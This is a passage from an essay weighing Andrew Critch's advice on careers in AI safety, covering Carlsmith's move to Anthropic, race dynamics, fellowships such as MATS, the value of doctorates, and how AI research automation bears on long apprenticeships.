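Carlsmith has a specific job meant to reduce risk, rather than just working where AI is built, but it is less clear whether the job passes Critch's test. Carlsmith himself raises the main objection, that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. One of his answers is that systems might cause a catastrophe while following badly chosen instructions, which is a definite way his work could reduce risk. Another is that he wouldn't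 be surprised if such documents mattered in ways he can't yet foresee, which is uncomfortably close to what Critch heard from the people who study tree roots. A commenter accused him of contorting his reasoning to justify taking the job. Another replied that he might simply weigh the arguments differently. That is fair, and readers can at least check his reasons because he wrote them down.

Carlsmith also wrote the post to avoid giving false reassurance. He knows that people may take his arrival as an endorsement, so he lists his disagreements. He thinks he is considerably more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, and he would probably push harder for regulation. He and the company agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. This answers Critch's second claim well for people who read the post, but not for those who only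 hear that another well-known person worried about AI has joined.

Money is harder to deal with. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity, when he might have to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe and lose a lot of money by saying so. Carlsmith plans to manage his finances so that neither leaving nor a fall in the shares would cause him hardship, but concedes that some risk of distorted incentives remains. The commenter's point gets stronger as an employee gains authority, because someone who helps decide whether a model is safe can do more to protect the value of their shares than a bystander can.

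### Anthropic and the race

Anthropic is the obvious test of Critch's third claim. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021 to start it, and 80,000 Hours links their departure to differences over safety. They had worked near the technology and then founded a competitor, much as Critch had feared, though in the same region rather than on a new continent.

Defenders of such a company argue that some useful things are easier to do, or only possible, at the frontier. It can study the most capable models, warn others credibly about dangers and set standards that rivals copy. As an example of such a standard, 80,000 Hours cites Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", a set of commitments to have certain safeguards in place before its models reached certain levels of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year. (80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its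 largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.) When Carlsmith imagines a world without Anthropic, it seems worse to him, but he admits that the comparison depends on what its staff would be doing instead.

Critics expected the competition to outweigh these benefits. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that OpenAI's push to scale up its models led Google and others to copy and compete with it, and that Anthropic seemed to be on a similar path. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors believed Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier. He thinks the company made some sacrifice to hold back for a time, so its reluctance was probably genuine, but it has since changed course. Critch's third claim would look roughly like this in practice. Founders who sincerely want to be careful find they need a leading model to have any influence,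 and then have to keep up with everyone else.

Carlsmith also mentioned complaints that Anthropic had quietly weakened its responsible scaling policy, for example by no longer requiring protection against theft of a model by employees with access to it. He had not looked into the changes in detail and thought they might have been reasonable, but he concluded that voluntary policies a company can revise are a limited safeguard, especially as competition grows. This weakens the best part of the defence, because the policy is the main example of the standard-setting that might justify having another company at the frontier. Carlsmith also wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race by itself, and that he wished he were more confident it would.

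Anthropic's defenders can answer that a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on. Carlsmith makes a version of this argument, since some developers say they will go ahead regardless. It is also unclear whether AI would be advancing more slowly without Anthropic. Companies compete for the same chips, investors and engineers, so a new company takes resources from its rivals but also pushes them to move faster, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

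Another competitor also makes things worse in a simpler way, by adding one more company at the frontier that has to agree to any voluntary pause. This is true even of a company whose founders started it because they were worried about AI. In September 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate such a pause with rival companies, and Siddiqui noted that it could be hard to get them to agree.

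## Learning before contributing, and the routes into the field since 2018

Critch's two steps for the individual address the same self-deception he warns advisers about. A first-year doctoral student can rarely do anything that makes AI safer. A student who has to justify every project as a contribution to safety will therefore have only weak justifications, and some reason not to examine them closely. Under Critch's rule, early work need only teach the student something, so the student doesn't need those justifications.

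Suppose a student wants to know how AI systems learn what people prefer, and spends three months rebuilding a published system that does this. The student may learn a great deal about how such systems go wrong, and can honestly tell a supervisor that this is the purpose. Calling the project safety research would be a stretch, because nobody needs a second copy of the system. In Critch's terms, the student is still in "consume" mode despite having produced something, because the value of the rebuilt system lies in what the student learned.

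Once the student moves to "produce" mode, their work should have to pass the same test of relevance as the research on tree roots.

Critch doesn't say how students can tell that they have reached this point. "I'm still learning" can become a rationalisation too, and it is harder to check than a claim about safety, because only the student knows what they learned from a project. Students could partly guard against this by writing down a question before they start and trying to answer it for a colleague afterwards.

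### Can people learn research by consuming?

One commenter on the post agreed that skills should come before results but objected to spending most of an early career in "consume" mode. The commenter argued that such a student gets no practice at producing valuable research and doesn't find out whether they are suited to it. The commenter had met people who absorbed huge amounts of material during their studies and were lost when they had to find a problem nobody had written about.

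This objection is only partly fair to Critch, whose student would be writing code and papers from the start. But producing something *valuable* is a separate skill, and students need other people's reactions to find out whether they have it. A student who judges every project by what it taught could put off getting those reactions for years.

Another commenter thought graduate school was a very expensive way to learn what AI safety requires. Others replied that good universities in the United States and continental Europe pay their doctoral students, and that a first-year student in Switzerland earned about $40,000 without teaching. A funded doctorate avoids the fees but still takes years.

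### Three years of savings

Critch had given quite different advice a few months earlier. In *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, Raymond Arnold reports asking him what people who wanted to donate to AI safety should do. Critch answered, roughly, that anyone with three years of savings should quit their job, study the AI landscape full-time, work out what to do, and do it.

Arnold found this a little extreme and added several caveats. The savings should cover a comfortable life, and the studying should take six months to two years, with the remaining money held in reserve so that financial worry doesn't interfere with thinking. The plan suits people who can already direct their own study towards a vague goal and aren't already doing something comparably important. They need not become AI researchers. Critch wanted more people who understood both the technology and the politics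 between organisations, because he had nobody he could trust to complete a complicated assignment.

Both pieces of advice concern free time. Critch had praised doctorates for offering it, and savings can buy it for someone who has left university. He told current students to take advantage of already having time to think.

When Arnold reposted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum later in 2018, a commenter argued that this was a poor way to grow a field. The commenter said it selects for people who have savings, very strong motivation, a tolerance for long isolation and the ability to turn insights into papers, and will miss talented people who lack any one of these. The commenter also argued that studying alone is inefficient when researchers share many important ideas only in conversation, and that the individual takes the financial risk while others get most of the benefit, although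 the community could easily share the cost. The commenter asked why AI safety should train people so differently from physics or machine learning.

Arnold replied that the advice was for a particular group of people, not a plan for the whole field, which should also build mentoring programmes. He agreed that having mentors and companions is better, but there weren't enough mentors, so it was necessary to select people who could manage without one. This is a reasonable defence of the advice in 2018, but in making it he concedes the commenter's main point, that the method selects people by something other than their talent for the work.

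### The 4% who make 64% of the advances

A commenter on the 2018 email argued for growing the field even if Critch was right about rationalisation. Suppose 20% of the people in a field make 80% of its important advances, and the same split holds within that 20%. Then 4% of the people (0.2 × 0.2) make 64% of the advances (0.8 × 0.8). The commenter identified this 4% with the people who choose their work strategically, such as the climate scientist who has estimated the chance of success. A field that kept everyone else out would lose the other 36% of advances. The commenter suggested growing the field as much as possible and expecting a small share of the newcomers to be strategic.

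The arithmetic is correct, but the commenter assumed the figures. On these numbers, one strategic person makes as many advances as about 43 of the others, so finding or training a few more strategic people could be worth more than a lot of general growth. The 80/20 rule also doesn't show that the top 4% are the strategic ones. They might be lucky or have better supervisors. The argument also assumes that newcomers do no harm, which Critch disputes in his warning to advisers. The argument is strongest where nobody can tell in advance who will be strategic.

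### From self-study to paid fellowships

The field now pays many people to learn. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the field grew from 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, with technical work doubling and non-technical work growing fivefold. One reader thought the count was much too low because it left out dozens of organisations that do some safety work.

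A newcomer in 2026 can start with an online course and then apply for a fellowship, which offers a few months of pay and a mentor. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes for people outside the usual academic and company hiring routes. Larkin notes that most of them require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning.

One of the best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Its winter 2027 programme lasts twelve weeks and, MATS says, pays $6,400 a month plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. This addresses the forum commenter's complaint about savings and isolation fairly directly. In 2026 MATS moved to three fellowships a year and added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

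MATS is hard to get into. According to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. The applicants outnumbered the people doing technical safety work in 2025 by more than three to one. MATS used scores from a language model to remove 1,187 applicants before any mentor saw their applications.

MATS has also studied whether it selects the right people, which Critch never did for his Berkeley filter. MATS (2026) found that a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Everything in the applications together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors rated only the people MATS accepted, so these figures don't show how many of the applicants the test kept out would have struggled and how many would have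 done well.

Fellows often stay in the field. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Anthropic has run a four-month fellowship since early 2025 and has had more than 200 fellows. Over 65% published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to a full-time safety job at the company. OpenAI (2026) started a pilot fellowship for outside researchers in September. These figures don't measure how much the programmes changed people's careers, because programmes this selective will admit many people who would have found safety jobs anyway.

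A 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni gives a rough idea of what fellows think they gained. They most often credited the programme's effect on them to improved skills, with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé got 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21, so credentials and contacts together got more than twice as many mentions as skills. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to fill it in.

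References matter a great deal to employers, too. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations still had too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired people who needed little supervision. They trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a colleague's recommendation, more than degrees, interviews or even publications. The shortage of mentors that Arnold described has persisted as the field has grown, and for many applicants it now means a shortage of fellowship places. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg wrote in December 2026 about applying for AI safety positions for months, mostly without success.

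Fellowships don't fit neatly into Critch's two steps. Anthropic expects its fellows to aim for public output, usually a paper, within four months, so they are in "produce" mode almost from the first day, and their work is called safety research whether or not it turns out to be useful. This could bring back the pressure to rationalise. However, Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, so a newcomer doesn't have to invent a story about why the work matters. The drawback is that the fellow fills a gap the mentor has noticed, which may not be the gap in the fellow's own understanding.

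### The dispute over doctorates

With paid alternatives available, people in the field disagree about whether a doctorate is still worth it. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues against one, based on the experience of someone who started a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. A doctorate takes three to seven years. Students often work alone, with perhaps one meeting a week with a supervisor who may not know their topic, and can wait months to learn whether a project worked. They lack the computing power and access to unreleased models that company researchers have, and they hear late, if at all, about the problems those researchers face. Most academic papers have no practical effect. Companies and safety organisations care more about evidence of good work than about degrees, and the people who led interpretability research at Google and Anthropic had no graduate degrees.

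The same essay gives good reasons to do a doctorate. A student with real freedom can gradually develop "research taste", the ability to tell good ideas from bad, by trying ideas and watching some fail. Some doctoral programmes are also easier to get into than a safety organisation. A student who cares about safety may also take a place that would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in it, whereas a safety organisation would have hired someone else who cared.

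A commenter went further and advised anyone who wants to do research to get a doctorate if they can, because it is the easiest way for people without research funding to get it. Students can also attend fellowships and training programmes during the degree. The essay's author agreed that the lack of computing power was only a moderate problem, since students can do interpretability work, build benchmarks or look for models' weaknesses without training a large model.

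Much of this dispute depends on what the student wants from a doctorate. Critch has in mind a student who needs time to pursue their own questions, and he and the commenter agree that a good doctorate offers that. Someone who already knows how to do research and mainly wants a safety job gets less from it. Critch also warns that professors sometimes hire students for a fixed project, which takes away the freedom that makes a doctorate attractive.

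A doctorate also puts researchers in contact with people who don't share the field's assumptions, a benefit applicants may not think about. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community whose members often live, work and socialise together, depend on a small circle of funders, and publish much of their work without formal peer review. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving, the largest of those funders, is also its own main funder.) Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods. Publishing without peer review is faster, and the head of one safety organisation told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which he considered far too long for work at the frontier. But someone who learns from a mentor in this community, and then gets a job on that mentor's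 recommendation, may never have to defend a project to a sceptic, so Critch's worry about unchecked reasons applies to groups as well as individuals.

### A long apprenticeship and short timelines

A long apprenticeship is worthwhile only if there is time to use what it teaches. In a 2021 post, *AI x-risk reduction*, an academic about to start a job at Cambridge estimated that a professor could train about ten new researchers in five years, against about three for someone in industry. The academic thought academia was clearly the better choice if AI that threatened humanity was at least five to ten years away, and agreed with a reader that the threshold for someone just starting a doctorate was more like 10 to 15 years, or 2031 to 2036.

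In Arnold's account, Critch thought there might be only ten years left, and he was still recommending graduate school a few months later. A student who took that advice in 2018 and finished in five or six years would have had about four years of that decade left to contribute. A student who starts in 2027 would finish between 2030 and 2034. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic in May 2026 that there is a 60% chance of AI research being automated by the end of 2028. If Clark is right, that student would more likely than not still be in graduate school when it happened.

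Todd now recommends a much faster route. In his plan, a newcomer starts with eleven readings and an introductory course, then chooses between technical research, policy or communications, and running organisations. Next, they ask people at organisations they admire what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. They also apply widely and complete a project to show employers. Todd thinks people with no background in AI can move into many of these jobs within a couple of months.

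This contradicts Critch less than it seems to, because Todd was talking mainly about operations, communications and policy. An experienced accountant or press officer already has professional training and only needs to learn about AI. Critch was addressing people who had yet to learn to do research, and a three-month plan can't replace that training. Todd also considers scenarios ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest timeline. He thinks a new graduate should plan differently from a senior official, who already has influence to use.

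Automation could also change what there is to learn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its researchers use AI agents. In October, agents finished, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

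These figures, including the hours, are estimates for tasks that researchers chose to hand over. They don't show that an agent could do 46% of a junior researcher's job, much of which is deciding what to try next. But many juniors learn by doing tasks that take a few hours. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They also found that senior engineers got more out of AI tools, because they could recognise badly designed code that juniors accepted. A junior who hands over routine work may therefore miss the practice that would have taught them to check it.

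Those employers expected research taste to become more valuable, which would favour the long, self-directed learning that Critch recommended. But AI is getting better at research taste too. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours first. Experts and models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

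The experts couldn't use AI to design or interpret their experiments, so the test doesn't show how well a person and a model would do together. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave everyone the problem to solve. Choosing a good experiment for a given problem is only part of research taste, and Critch's second step depends at least as much on choosing a problem whose solution would make AI safer. Neither they nor OpenAI followed people who were learning to do research, so their results don't show whether working alongside such a model would build a student's research judgement or replace it.
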